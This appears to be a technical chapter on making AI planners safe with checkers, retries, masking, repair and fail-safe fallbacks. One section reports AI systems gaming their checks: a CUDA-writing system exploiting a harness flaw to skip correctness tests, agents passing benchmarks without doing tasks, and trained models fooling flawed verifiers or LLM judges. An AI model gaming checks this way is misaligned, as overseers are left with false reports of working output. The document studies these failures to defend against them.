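Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example on whether one sentence follows from the other. In general, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent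 judges.

The correct answers in this test were the majority opinions of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority views.

Even accurate judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that each err 8% of the time will both be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But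 a simple majority of the three strong models named above was slightly more accurate than the mixed panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

Adding judges can lower the share of released plans that are correct. The ceiling depends on f/t, so a majority vote lowers it whenever the vote raises f by a larger factor than t. This can happen when most of the judges accept the same wrong plans. In Iyengar's data on competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing a call to one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised f from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and t from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03.

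The vote lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved, so the extra calls were wasted but did no harm. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut f by a quarter and raised t by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, it raised the share of questions with a correct final answer by 4.8 percentage points. An engineer has to measure whether the vote helps, using plans already known to be correct or incorrect.

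### Planners that search for gaps

The formula assumes that f is the same on every attempt. That is reasonable for a planner that only samples, but not for a system that searches for the best-scoring plan that passes the check.

With B's deadline mistyped as 40, 44% of releases are correct if the wrapper releases the first plan that passes. If it instead collects many accepted plans and releases the one with the shortest drive, it almost always chooses C-A-B, and almost no releases are correct. Hard constraints usually rule out plans that would otherwise score well, so when a checker fails to enforce one, an optimiser tends to choose a plan that breaks it.

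This happened publicly in February 2025 with Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. An automatic harness tested whether each program gave the right output and measured its speed. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside user examined some of the programs and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the harness. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, on Hackster.io, quotes the company as admitting that a memory exploit had "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness" in a number of cases. The company then strengthened the harness.

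The search rewarded speed, and a program that avoids the correctness test can skip the work that makes it slow. The generated programs could also affect the harness, apparently because they could reach memory it used. A list of van stops is only data, so it can't interfere with a checker this way unless the parser has a bug. A plan written as a program, such as a script for a robot, could interfere if the checker runs it without isolation.

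Other harnesses have similar weaknesses. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks used to test AI agents. Advanced models could pass the checker without doing the task properly in 323 tasks (16%), even though they saw only the task description.

Training a planner against a fixed checker makes every plan that passes more likely, including plans the checker wrongly accepts. Retrying also favors such plans, but training does so more slowly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training the same model with an exact checker and with flawed ones. With the exact checker, the model's true score rose from 0.731 to 0.871. With one flawed checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In *Gaia2* (2026), a study of AI agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex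 code into its outputs, which caused the language model judging them to accept wrong ones.

A gap in the checker doesn't always lead to this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that training exploits a systematic false accept only if the model can come across its trigger. In one experiment it covers, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge tended to reward. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which models trained on programming tasks with naturally incomplete tests, and the reward they earned from wrong programs stayed flat throughout. The gaps differed from task to task, so there may have been no single trick for the models to learn. A checker that omits the same rule on every instance, such as the van's fuel limit, is more exposed.

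Retries are also risky when an instance has no feasible plan. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of whether coding agents cheat, found much more cheating on problems that were ambiguous or whose tests contradicted the instructions. On some of these, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. A planner is in the same position on an impossible instance, where p is zero. Any plan that passes is then a false accept, and a large retry budget gives the planner many chances to find one.

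### Defences

A sound checker is the best defence when the rules can be written as a program. The measures below are for requirements that can't be written that way, and for checkers that seem sound but have errors.

A **hidden second check** examines plans that the first checker has accepted. It should work differently from the first, because a second language-model judge would probably share many of the first one's errors. It is hidden in that its verdicts never reach the planner as error messages or training rewards, so the planner can't adapt to it.

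When the second checker rejects a plan that the first accepted, the wrapper can either retry or stop and call the dispatcher. In the example with a 69% ceiling, suppose the second checker catches 90% of false accepts and never rejects a correct plan. If the wrapper keeps retrying until a plan passes both checks, it eventually releases a correct plan on 96% of instances and a wrong one on 4%. If it stops at the first disagreement, it releases a correct plan on 69% and a wrong one on 3%, and the dispatcher handles the other 28%. The share of released plans that are correct is the same either way. But if the wrapper stops, someone looks at each disagreement and can repair the first checker, whereas a wrapper that retries treats a newly found gap as one more failed attempt.

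Engineers can also look for gaps in the checker before the planner exploits them. Zhong and colleagues propose a loop in which one model tries to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts and another repairs the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a checker on large numbers of generated answers and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter one. It also notes that finding no gaps this way doesn't prove that there are none.

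**f needs to be measured again whenever the planner changes**, because another planner's errors may be easier or harder to detect. A new prompt or a new form of error message can also change the planner's mistakes, so it calls for a new measurement too. To measure f, an engineer collects proposals from the planner in use, identifies the wrong ones by a slower, more reliable method, and counts how many of those the checker accepts. By the same 3/n rule as for delivery tests, showing that the ceiling is at least 99% when p = 0.1 takes about 2,700 wrong plans with no false accepts.

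Capping retries at N attempts keeps the chance of releasing a wrong plan to at most Nf. If f is one in 10,000, ten attempts carry a risk of at most one in 1,000, even on an instance with no feasible plan. This holds only if f is that low on that instance. Iyengar found that on one set of programming tasks f was zero for most tasks but high for a few, so an average over the set understates the risk on those few.

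**The system should log how many attempts each released plan took.** When time for manual checks is limited, reviewers should start with the plans that took the most attempts. In the mixture above, checking 100 plans accepted on the first attempt would find about 6 wrong ones, compared with about 72 among 100 accepted on the third. If plans accepted on later attempts are wrong much more often than early ones, the retry budget is too large for the checker. The log should also keep the rejected plans, since they show what the planner produced before a plan passed.

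## Masking and repair compared with rejection

Rejection discards a whole plan when any part of it violates a constraint. Masking blocks invalid next steps while the planner builds the plan, and repair turns a rejected plan into a feasible one. These methods release different plans even when they enforce the same constraints.

### The van under each method

The van's planner proposes B-A-C three times as often as A-B-C, so rejection releases B-A-C 75% of the time and A-B-C 25%. Rejection keeps the planner's relative probabilities for the feasible plans, even though B-A-C is the worse plan.

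Masking works one stop at a time. For the first stop, the planner chooses A with probability 0.2, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5. A mask with perfect foresight forbids exactly the stops that leave no feasible route, so it forbids C. It then rescales the other probabilities to add to 1, which gives 0.2/0.5 = 40% for A and 0.3/0.5 = 60% for B. The mask also forbids C as the second stop, so the van drives A-B-C 40% of the time and B-A-C 60%.

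The two methods differ in how they reassign the probability of the infeasible route A-C-B, which the planner produces half the time when it starts at A. Rejection spreads that probability over all the feasible plans, in proportion to their original probabilities. The mask gives it all to A-B-C, the only other route that starts at A. This helps here, but the mask would do the same if A-B-C were a terrible route.

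A simpler mask looks only one stop ahead and forbids a stop if the van would reach it late. C is ten minutes away and due by minute 55, so the mask allows it, and the planner still goes there first in half of its attempts. From C, the mask forbids B, which the van would reach at minute 40, and allows A. But the van reaches A at minute 30 and B is another ten minutes away, so the mask forbids the only customer left. Routes that start A-C also end with B forbidden. Altogether, 60% of attempts fail, the same as without the mask.

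A mask that looks two stops ahead is enough for this instance. It forbids any stop that would leave the van unable to reach some remaining customer on time, even by driving straight there. This rules out C at the start and gives the same result as perfect foresight. On longer routes the mask can still fail, because the van might be able to reach any one of the remaining customers on time but not all of them.

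For repair, suppose the wrapper replaces each rejected route with the closest feasible one, measuring distance by the number of swaps of neighbouring stops. C-A-B is two swaps from A-B-C and three from B-A-C. A-C-B is one swap from A-B-C and two from B-A-C. Both rejected routes therefore become A-B-C, whose share rises to 10% + 50% + 10% = 70%.

| Method | Attempts that give a plan | B-A-C | A-B-C | Average sum of arrival times |
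|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 40% | 75% | 25% | 95 |
| Mask looking one stop ahead, with retries | 40% | 75% | 25% | 95 |
| Mask with perfect foresight | 100% | 60% | 40% | 92 |
| Repair with the fewest swaps | 100% | 30% | 70% | 86 |

Repair does best here because the planner's most frequent route, C-A-B, is only slightly infeasible, and a small change turns it into the better feasible plan. This may be fairly common, since Jiang and colleagues found that many infeasible answers broke a constraint only slightly in exchange for a better score. The choice of method matters less if the wrapper collects several plans and releases the best. Even with rejection, ten accepted plans include A-B-C 94% of the time.

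Masks and repair operators are usually more complicated than the checker, so they are more likely to have bugs. The wrapper should still run the checker on their output, so that the release guarantee doesn't depend on their being correct.

### Why perfect masks are often out of reach

For some constraints, a perfect mask is easy to build. In a plain tour of cities, the mask only has to forbid the cities already visited. If the constraint is how much a van can carry, the van never reaches a dead end because it can always go back to the depot to empty its load.

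With deadlines, by contrast, computing a perfect mask is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. At the first stop, a perfect mask forbids every customer exactly when no feasible route exists, so computing it also decides whether any order meets all the deadlines, which is an NP-complete problem. As Bi and colleagues explain, a stop can be on time itself and still delay the van so much that it misses a later customer's deadline.

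One way round this is to use a quick, imperfect mask and backtrack when it leads to a dead end. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this in a neural routing solver. At each stop, the solver keeps a list of next customers that it hasn't ruled out. If the list is empty, it returns to the previous stop, crosses off the choice it made there and chooses again.

In the van example, the solver might first choose C. The van can then no longer reach B on time, so the solver goes back, crosses off C and chooses A with probability 40% or B with probability 60%. If it chooses A and then C, it goes back to A and chooses B next. The split between A and B is still 40:60, as it would be with perfect foresight. This holds in general if the solver can backtrack without limit and its probabilities don't depend on what it has already tried, because it crosses off only choices that can't lead to a valid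 route.

Li and colleagues prove that with unlimited backtracking, every route the solver outputs is feasible, provided the instance has a feasible route. In practice they limit the backtracking. When the solver reaches the limit, it lifts the mask and allows every unvisited customer, so it always finishes a route but may reach some customers late. The proof then no longer applies, so the wrapper still has to check the route.

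The backtracking limit rarely mattered in LMask's tests with time windows. On difficult instances with 100 stops and up to 300 backtracks per route, every route was feasible, and the whole test set took 18 seconds. PIP, a 2024 neural solver that looks ahead but does not backtrack, took 28 seconds and found no feasible route for 16.68% of the instances. Having PIP look three stops ahead instead of two made it about ten times slower and helped only a little. LMask's routes were on average 0.21% longer than those of PyVRP, a conventional solver that took 4.3 hours.

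Backtracking is slow when an early mistake leads to a dead end only much later. Li and colleagues give the example of a ship that has to collect cargo from 19 ports, each with a limit on how much the ship may be carrying when it leaves. The solver made one wrong choice at the ninth step and needed about 11,000 backtracks to undo it, because it first had to try a huge number of ways to continue from that choice.

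That search was probably unnecessary. To make sure that their ship instances were solvable, they used a known test, which is that a feasible order exists exactly when visiting the ports from the lowest limit to the highest is feasible. Applying this test to the remaining ports after each possible next stop would give a perfect mask with little computation, and the ship would never have to backtrack. This shortcut doesn't work for the van, because the time it takes to visit a set of customers depends on the order, while the total cargo from a set of ports does not.

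### Letting the planner break rules and then refining the plan

Another approach is to let the planner finish an infeasible route and then improve it. The 2026 solver from Bi and colleagues, called Construct-and-Refine, has one module that builds routes and another that changes them in a few steps, for example by removing up to four links and reconnecting the pieces. They tested it on 10,000 instances with time windows, with 20 refinement steps:

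| Stops | No feasible route, PIP alone | No feasible route, Construct-and-Refine | Total time, Construct-and-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.67% | 0.00% | 52 seconds |
| 100 | 6.96% | 0.02% | 2.4 minutes |

The builder in this version is based on PIP, so the table shows roughly what refinement adds. Most of the gain seems to come from training the two modules together. When Bi and colleagues attached a separately trained refiner to a finished PIP model, the failure rate at 50 stops fell only from 2.67% to 2.59%.

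Construct-and-Refine's results at 100 stops can't be compared directly with LMask's because its time windows were wider. On a tighter set, Construct-and-Refine, which was trained only on the wider windows, failed on 3.52% of instances. Unlike LMask with unlimited backtracking, it has no theoretical guarantee of feasibility. But a wrapper with a sound checker can use either solver safely, and both leave few instances for the fallback.

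Bi and colleagues also found that a mask can make plans worse even when it is easy to compute. They tested a problem with several vans, limited capacity, a maximum route length and time windows. The strict mask ruled out more than 60% of the customers, which left the network little to explore during training. With the mask, the network's routes for 100 customers were 7.0% longer than a conventional solver's. When they relaxed the mask and penalised violations instead, the routes were 1.6% shorter than the solver's, and every instance still got a feasible plan.

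### Masking a language model's output

Language models can also use a mask. In grammar-constrained decoding, a grammar describes every permitted output, such as a list of valid customer numbers in square brackets. Before the model writes each token, a parser works out which tokens the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens and draws one of them.

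If generation finishes, the output always fits the grammar. However, the mask changes the probabilities of the permitted outputs, as it did for the van, sometimes drastically. Suppose a planner proposes A-C-B with probability 0.899, B-A-C with 0.1 and A-B-C with 0.001. Rejection releases B-A-C 99% of the time. A perfect mask releases A-B-C 90% of the time, because it lets the planner start at A, as it usually does, and then forces it to go to B, which it almost never does after A. A-B-C happens to be a good route for the van, but if a model's probabilities reflect quality at all, its least likely continuations will usually be poor.

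In 2024, Park, Wang and colleagues proposed a correction called grammar-aligned decoding. It records the dead ends it finds and gradually adjusts the probabilities, so that its output approaches the distribution that rejection would give. This can take thousands of samples, and the early ones can be far from that distribution.

The distortion measurably reduces accuracy. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn 1,034 questions into database queries. Llama-3.1-70B's queries returned the right result 62.7% of the time with a grammar mask and 67.6% of the time with plain rejection, which needed only 1.15 attempts per question. If most of a model's attempts already pass, a mask saves very little and may make the output worse.

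### Rejection that learns from its failures

Plain rejection takes a lot of computation when few attempts pass. Parys and colleagues propose a method that produces the same output distribution as plain rejection with fewer wasted attempts. It keeps a tree of the dead ends it has found and lowers the probability of every path that leads towards them.

For a partial plan u, let s(u) be the probability that the planner's continuation of u avoids every recorded dead end. At first s(u) = 1 everywhere, so the first attempt is an ordinary sample. After that, the method chooses the next step a with probability

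P(a | u) × s(ua) / s(u),

where P(a | u) is the planner's own probability and ua is the partial plan with a added.

Suppose the van's first attempt is C-A-B. A check that looks one stop ahead finds that B is late both after C-A and directly after C. This rules out every route starting with C, so s(C) = 0. The remaining routes have a total probability of 0.5, of which 0.4 is feasible, so the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 80%.

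If the next attempt is A-C-B, the method records that dead end too, and s(A) falls to 0.5. For the empty plan, s is now 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. The van therefore starts at A with probability 0.2 × 0.5/0.4 = 25% and at B with probability 75%. Every further attempt passes, and the split between A and B is the same as with rejection. A mask would start the van at A with probability 40%, because it doesn't account for how often the planner fails after A.

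Parys and colleagues prove that, in general, the accepted outputs have exactly the same distribution as under plain rejection and the acceptance rate never falls. They also record every forbidden next token along each sampled output, not just the one that caused the failure, which makes the tree grow much faster.

The tests covered three planning problems: stacking blocks, moving crates and scheduling satellite observations. The grammar covered only the form of the plan, such as the names of actions and the number of objects each one takes, and not whether the actions would work. With two Qwen models, 66% and 70% of attempts fitted the grammar, compared with 38% and 41% for plain rejection. With Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 61%, while plain rejection failed to produce 100 plans that fitted the grammar within 1,000 attempts.

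With a mask, every attempt fitted the grammar, but fewer of the plans made sense. Parys and colleagues measured how many of the plans that fitted the grammar started well, meaning that the first four actions could be carried out and the goal was still reachable. This was true of 2.7% to 6.9% of the plans from the adaptive method, and 1.0% to 2.1% of those from the mask. For a wrapper, the useful figure is the number of good starts per 100 attempts, which is the product of the two rates:

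| Model | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stopped at the limit | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

With the larger Qwen model, even plain rejection gave slightly more good starts than the mask. The figures are rough, because these are small, older models that plan badly with any method and the test had only four tasks per problem. But they show that guaranteeing the format with a mask can lower the chance of getting a plan that works.

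The adaptive method has two limits that matter for planning. It has to read and change the model's token probabilities, which many hosted models don't allow. It also learns little from faults that appear late in the plan. If a twenty-stop route becomes late only at the last customer, a rejection may rule out just that one order. In an extreme case, Parys and colleagues required a line that the model almost never wrote, and fewer than 0.1% of 2,000 attempts passed, even with the adaptive method.

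### What a repair operator must do

Repair keeps most of a failed plan. Liu and colleagues use it in FALCON, where a language model writes solutions to seven optimisation problems. They define a repair operator R by three properties, which use two measures. The first, v(x), is the size of the violation in plan x, and is zero exactly when x is feasible. The second, d, is the distance between two plans.

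1. R(x) is feasible for every proposed plan x.
2. If x is already feasible, R(x) = x.
3. The change is in proportion to the violation: d(R(x), x) ≤ αv(x) for some constant α.

The repair operators are simple. For a tour of cities, FALCON deletes repeat visits and inserts each missing city where it adds the least distance. If a van is overloaded, FALCON splits its route in two. For an independent set, it removes one point from each linked pair.

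The third property limits how much repair can cost. Suppose a plan's cost f changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then

f(R(x)) − f(x) ≤ L × d(R(x), x) ≤ Lαv(x).

For the van, let d be the number of swaps, v the total minutes late and f the driving time. C-A-B is 10 minutes late and needs two swaps, which gives α = 2/10 = 0.2, and the other infeasible orders need a smaller α. One swap changes the driving time by at most 20 minutes, so the bound for C-A-B is 40 + 20 × 0.2 × 10 = 80 minutes. The repaired route takes 50 minutes and the longest of the six orders takes only 70, so the bound is correct but useless here.

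It is more informative when α and L are small, but it still compares the repaired plan with the original proposal, not with the best feasible plan. If the planner proposes a very long route with one small fault, repair removes the fault but leaves the route very long.

Liu and colleagues tested FALCON on 100 instances of each problem, and all its solutions were feasible. When they removed the repair step, feasibility fell to 94% on travelling-salesman instances, where the goal is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, and to 85% on vehicle-routing instances. Repair took less than 0.5% of the running time.

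This comparison probably makes rejection look worse than it is. FALCON draws up to 64 solutions and returns the one with the best objective value, and its published procedure doesn't test feasibility when choosing. Without repair, it could therefore return a short route that overloads a van instead of a feasible plan. In the same paper, LLMCoSolver reached 100% on both problems with eight samples and no repair. Repair had a clearer advantage on independent sets, where LLMCoSolver reached 94% with eight samples and FALCON reached 100% with one.

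Repair also worked with a weaker planner that had only learned to imitate good solutions, raising the share of feasible vehicle routes from 59% to 100%. But the resulting routes were 5.7% longer than the reference solutions, compared with 3.5% for the full system.

The vehicle-routing operator also shows why the wrapper should check repaired plans. The procedure Liu and colleagues published never removes a customer who appears in two vans' routes, although each customer may be visited only once. The program they ran presumably handles this, given its perfect score. But someone who built the operator from the published steps could release infeasible plans while relying on a proof that this was impossible.

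### When repair can be guaranteed

FALCON's guarantee depends on its choice of problems, because each of the seven has a feasible solution that is easy to construct. For example, any order of the cities is a valid tour, customers can be moved from an overloaded van to another van, and the empty set satisfies a rule against choosing linked points. In the worst case, the operator can return one of these solutions.

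None of the seven has deadlines. Unless P = NP, which most researchers think is false, no fast repair operator for a single van with deadlines can return a feasible route whenever one exists. If such an operator existed, we could give it the customers in any order and check whether its output met every deadline. This would quickly determine whether a feasible route existed, which is an NP-complete problem.

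Repair becomes easy again if the problem is changed so that the dispatcher has a spare van for every customer. Each van can then drive straight to one customer, and on the example instance they would arrive at minutes 10, 20 and 10, all on time. Splitting late routes between vans would always work, as long as each customer can be reached from the depot in time. The difficulty comes from having only one van, or a fixed number of them.

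A repair method that sometimes fails is still useful if a checker tests its output. If it fixes half of the van's rejected routes, the acceptance rate rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The chance that three independent attempts all fail then drops from 21.6% to 2.7%. The method doesn't need a proof that it always works, because the checker rejects any plan the method fails to fix.

### Projection for continuous plans

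When a plan consists of numbers, such as times, speeds or power levels, repair can use projection, which moves the plan to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. A projection layer does this at the end of a neural network, so the network can learn during training how projection will change its output.

Suppose the van's order is fixed as A-B-C and the planner proposes arrival times of 12, 28 and 52 minutes. All three meet the deadlines, but the drive from B to C takes 30 minutes and the plan allows only 24. The nearest feasible times are 12, 25 and 55. The projection moves B three minutes earlier and C three minutes later because splitting the missing six minutes equally changes the plan least, measured by straight-line distance.

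This is easy because the constraints are linear. For example, C's time must exceed B's by at least 30 and at most 55. Such constraints define a convex set, so any point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. A convex set that includes its boundary has exactly one point nearest to any proposal, and standard algorithms can find it efficiently for linear constraints. Projection also has all three properties of a repair operator here, provided a feasible point exists.

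Projection can't choose the order of the stops. If the planner fixes the order as A-C-B, no arrival times meet the deadlines, so there is nothing to project onto. The feasible plans for all six orders together don't form a convex set, because a plan halfway between A-B-C and B-A-C would require the van to be in two places at once. A planner for such problems can choose the order by one of the other methods and use projection only for the times.

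Many projection algorithms also approach the answer in steps and stop when they are close enough, so C's time might come out as 55.000001 minutes, which a strict checker would reject. Projecting onto slightly tighter limits, such as 54.99 minutes instead of 55, avoids most of these rejections without relaxing the real deadline.

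## What the system does when no plan passes

Retries, masks and repair make it less likely that an instance ends without a feasible plan, but some still do, and the wrapper then needs a fallback. A system is fail-safe if it causes no harm when it can't do its job. For example, a railway signal can be designed to turn red when its circuit breaks, which delays trains but prevents a collision. A wrapper that releases nothing is fail-safe only if whatever the plan controls is safe without one. This is true of a van in the depot without a route, but not of an aircraft in flight without steering commands.

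### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs | What it costs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | A recipient that can cope without a plan | Missed deliveries | The system is already moving, or a customer urgently needs the delivery |
| Keep the last accepted plan | A stored plan that still applies | New orders have to wait | The situation has changed and the plan is now infeasible |
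| Call a simpler, trusted planner | A second planner and time to run it | Worse plans and another program to maintain | It starts too late or uses the same wrong data |
| Stop in a safe state | A safe state within reach | The service stops and may block others | No safe state is within reach, or the stopping place is dangerous |
| Ask a person | Someone with the time and information to decide | Wages and delay | The person answers too late or misjudges the situation |

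Returning nothing works well for one part of a system if another part can take over. Powell and colleagues describe this design in the Airbus A320, where each flight-control computer runs two independently designed programs and cuts off its own output if their results differ. The computer in charge regularly signals to the others that it is working, and if it fails, the next one takes over without a noticeable jerk. Four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and the pilots have a limited manual backup if all four fail.

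The wrapper must recheck an old plan against the current constraints before using it. Suppose yesterday's route was B-A-C, which reaches A at minute 30. If A's deadline today is minute 20, that route is infeasible, even though A-B-C would still work. Plans from a simpler planner or a dispatcher need the same check.

Human help can also make things worse. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) describes a driverless Waymo taxi that got stuck beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It requested remote help twice, which added to the problem, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The trip took more than ten minutes longer than it should have.

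Combining fallbacks often works better than relying on one. In the rover design from Powell and colleagues, if every planner fails in a row from the same starting state, the software alerts the operator so that the rover can go into a safe state, which gives the operator time to think.

### Making sure a fallback always exists

If the system is moving, it may be too late to look for a fallback once a plan has been rejected. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall 35 metres away. Every second, its planner proposes a plan for the next second. The brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop.

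A checker that only tests whether the car will hit the wall during the next second would let it drive on for three seconds, leaving it 5 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time. A better checker also requires the car to still be able to stop before the wall at the end of each second. It accepts the first two seconds of driving, which leave the car 15 metres from the wall, and rejects the third. The car then brakes and stops 5 metres from the wall.

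The general rule has three parts:

1. The system starts in a state with a verified fallback, which is a course of action that keeps it safe indefinitely. Standing still in a parking space is one example.
2. The wrapper accepts a new plan only if the plan is safe until the next check and a verified fallback exists from every state the system could be in by then.
3. If no new plan passes, the system carries out its current fallback.

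We can prove by induction that this keeps the system safe. The system starts with a verified fallback. Suppose it also has one at check k. If the wrapper accepts a new plan, the system reaches check k + 1 safely with a verified fallback. If the wrapper accepts nothing, the system follows its current fallback, which keeps it safe, and the rest of that fallback is a verified fallback at check k + 1. The system therefore reaches every later check safely with a verified fallback.

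This extends the release guarantee over time, but not the delivery guarantee, because the car stays parked if the planner never proposes an acceptable plan.

### What the induction assumes

The second part of the rule refers to every state the system could be in, and that set of states depends on a model of the brakes, the computer and everything else on the road.

On a wet road, the car might slow by only 4 metres per second every second and need 12.5 metres to stop. If the brakes also take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 3 metres first, for a total of 15.5 metres. A checker that allows for both has to reject the second second of driving, because it would bring the car to 15 metres from the wall. The car brakes before then and stops 9.5 metres from the wall. A checker that assumes a dry road and instant brakes allows that second of driving. If the road is wet and the brakes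 respond late, the car then hits the wall at 2 metres per second.

A wall stays where it is, but other drivers move, so the fallback has to be safe for everything the model allows them to do. If the model allows any parked car to pull out at any moment, almost no plan will pass on a city street, but if it doesn't, the guarantee doesn't cover accidents that start with a parked car pulling out.

The final state must also remain safe. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is safe only as long as the drivers behind it brake.

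### Simplex

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, uses this idea in control systems. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-tested one is ready to take over. The system rejects any command from the complex controller that might lead to a state the simple one couldn't stabilise.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out an advantage of Simplex over the recovery block. The recovery block's acceptance test has to judge whether a result is correct, which may be impossible for a complicated flight command. Simplex only needs to establish that the aircraft will still be recoverable after the command.

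Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which can't stop in mid-air but can switch to a simpler way of flying. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses rules that had been in service for more than 25 years on the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

A sorting program shows what else the design requires. An unverified fast program sorts a list while a timer runs. If it finishes late or the result is out of order, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead. The fast program can modify the list only through a verified interface, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. This prevents the kind of error that Melliar-Smith's acceptance test could miss.

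The fallback is reliable only if the complex part can't corrupt it, it always runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. Physical damage can violate the last condition, because a simple controller designed for an undamaged aircraft may not be able to fly a damaged one. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore uses a more robust backup controller and adds a monitor that can switch to it when the system stops behaving as expected.

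### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a "shield" that either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more could flow in before the valve can close. It also makes the learner keep the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 could drain away while the valve is shut.

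An algorithm finds these limits by treating the task as a game between the system and its environment. Before the learner starts, the algorithm finds the set of all states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does within the model. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in this set. Every state in the set has at least one such action, so there is always a safe action to allow. The induction is the same as for the car, but the algorithm finds all the fallbacks in advance instead of one at every check.

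In one experiment, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Computing the shield took two seconds. The method is harder to use on busy streets, which have far more possible states.

The model can also be wrong. If 3 litres flow into the tank in one second, the model no longer applies. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, every later action then counts as safe, so the shield stops restricting the learner just when something unexpected has happened. An engineer should detect this case separately and switch to another fallback, such as shutting off the water supply by hand.

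### Fail-safe motion planning for cars

The best evidence from real roads comes from Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their software sits between a car's planner and its controls. For each motion the planner proposes, it calculates everywhere other road users could legally be over the next few seconds. It then finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still escape, and attaches a fail-safe trajectory there, such as braking to a standstill or swerving into a free lane. The car may carry out only a verified combination of the proposed motion up to that point and the fail-safe trajectory. If the software can't find a new verified combination, the car continues with the previous one, including its fail-safe trajectory.

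In one test, a BMW ran with a planner built to drive dangerously, which chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. When the planner accelerated the car towards a foam dummy without reacting to it, the safety software braked and stopped the car just in front of the dummy. The car remained safe in all 127 driving experiments, though these used simple scenes with foam dummies or simulated traffic.

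To find out how often the software would intervene in real traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They later ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver's control inputs as the proposed motion. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and found a fail-safe trajectory in 98.36% of them. They examined the other 101 cases by hand:

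| Reason for the rejection | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | yes |
| The data about the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road | 3 | yes |
| The software didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| The solver failed to find a fail-safe trajectory | 14 | no |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | no |

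About half of the rejections were therefore false rejects. They would have caused little trouble, since the longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. But a human was driving and the software never took control. These drives show how often it would intervene, but not what would happen afterwards, because a car that brakes unexpectedly changes how the drivers around it behave.

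Adding the right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of false rejects, but the software could then accept a turn that is safe only if an oncoming driver gives way.

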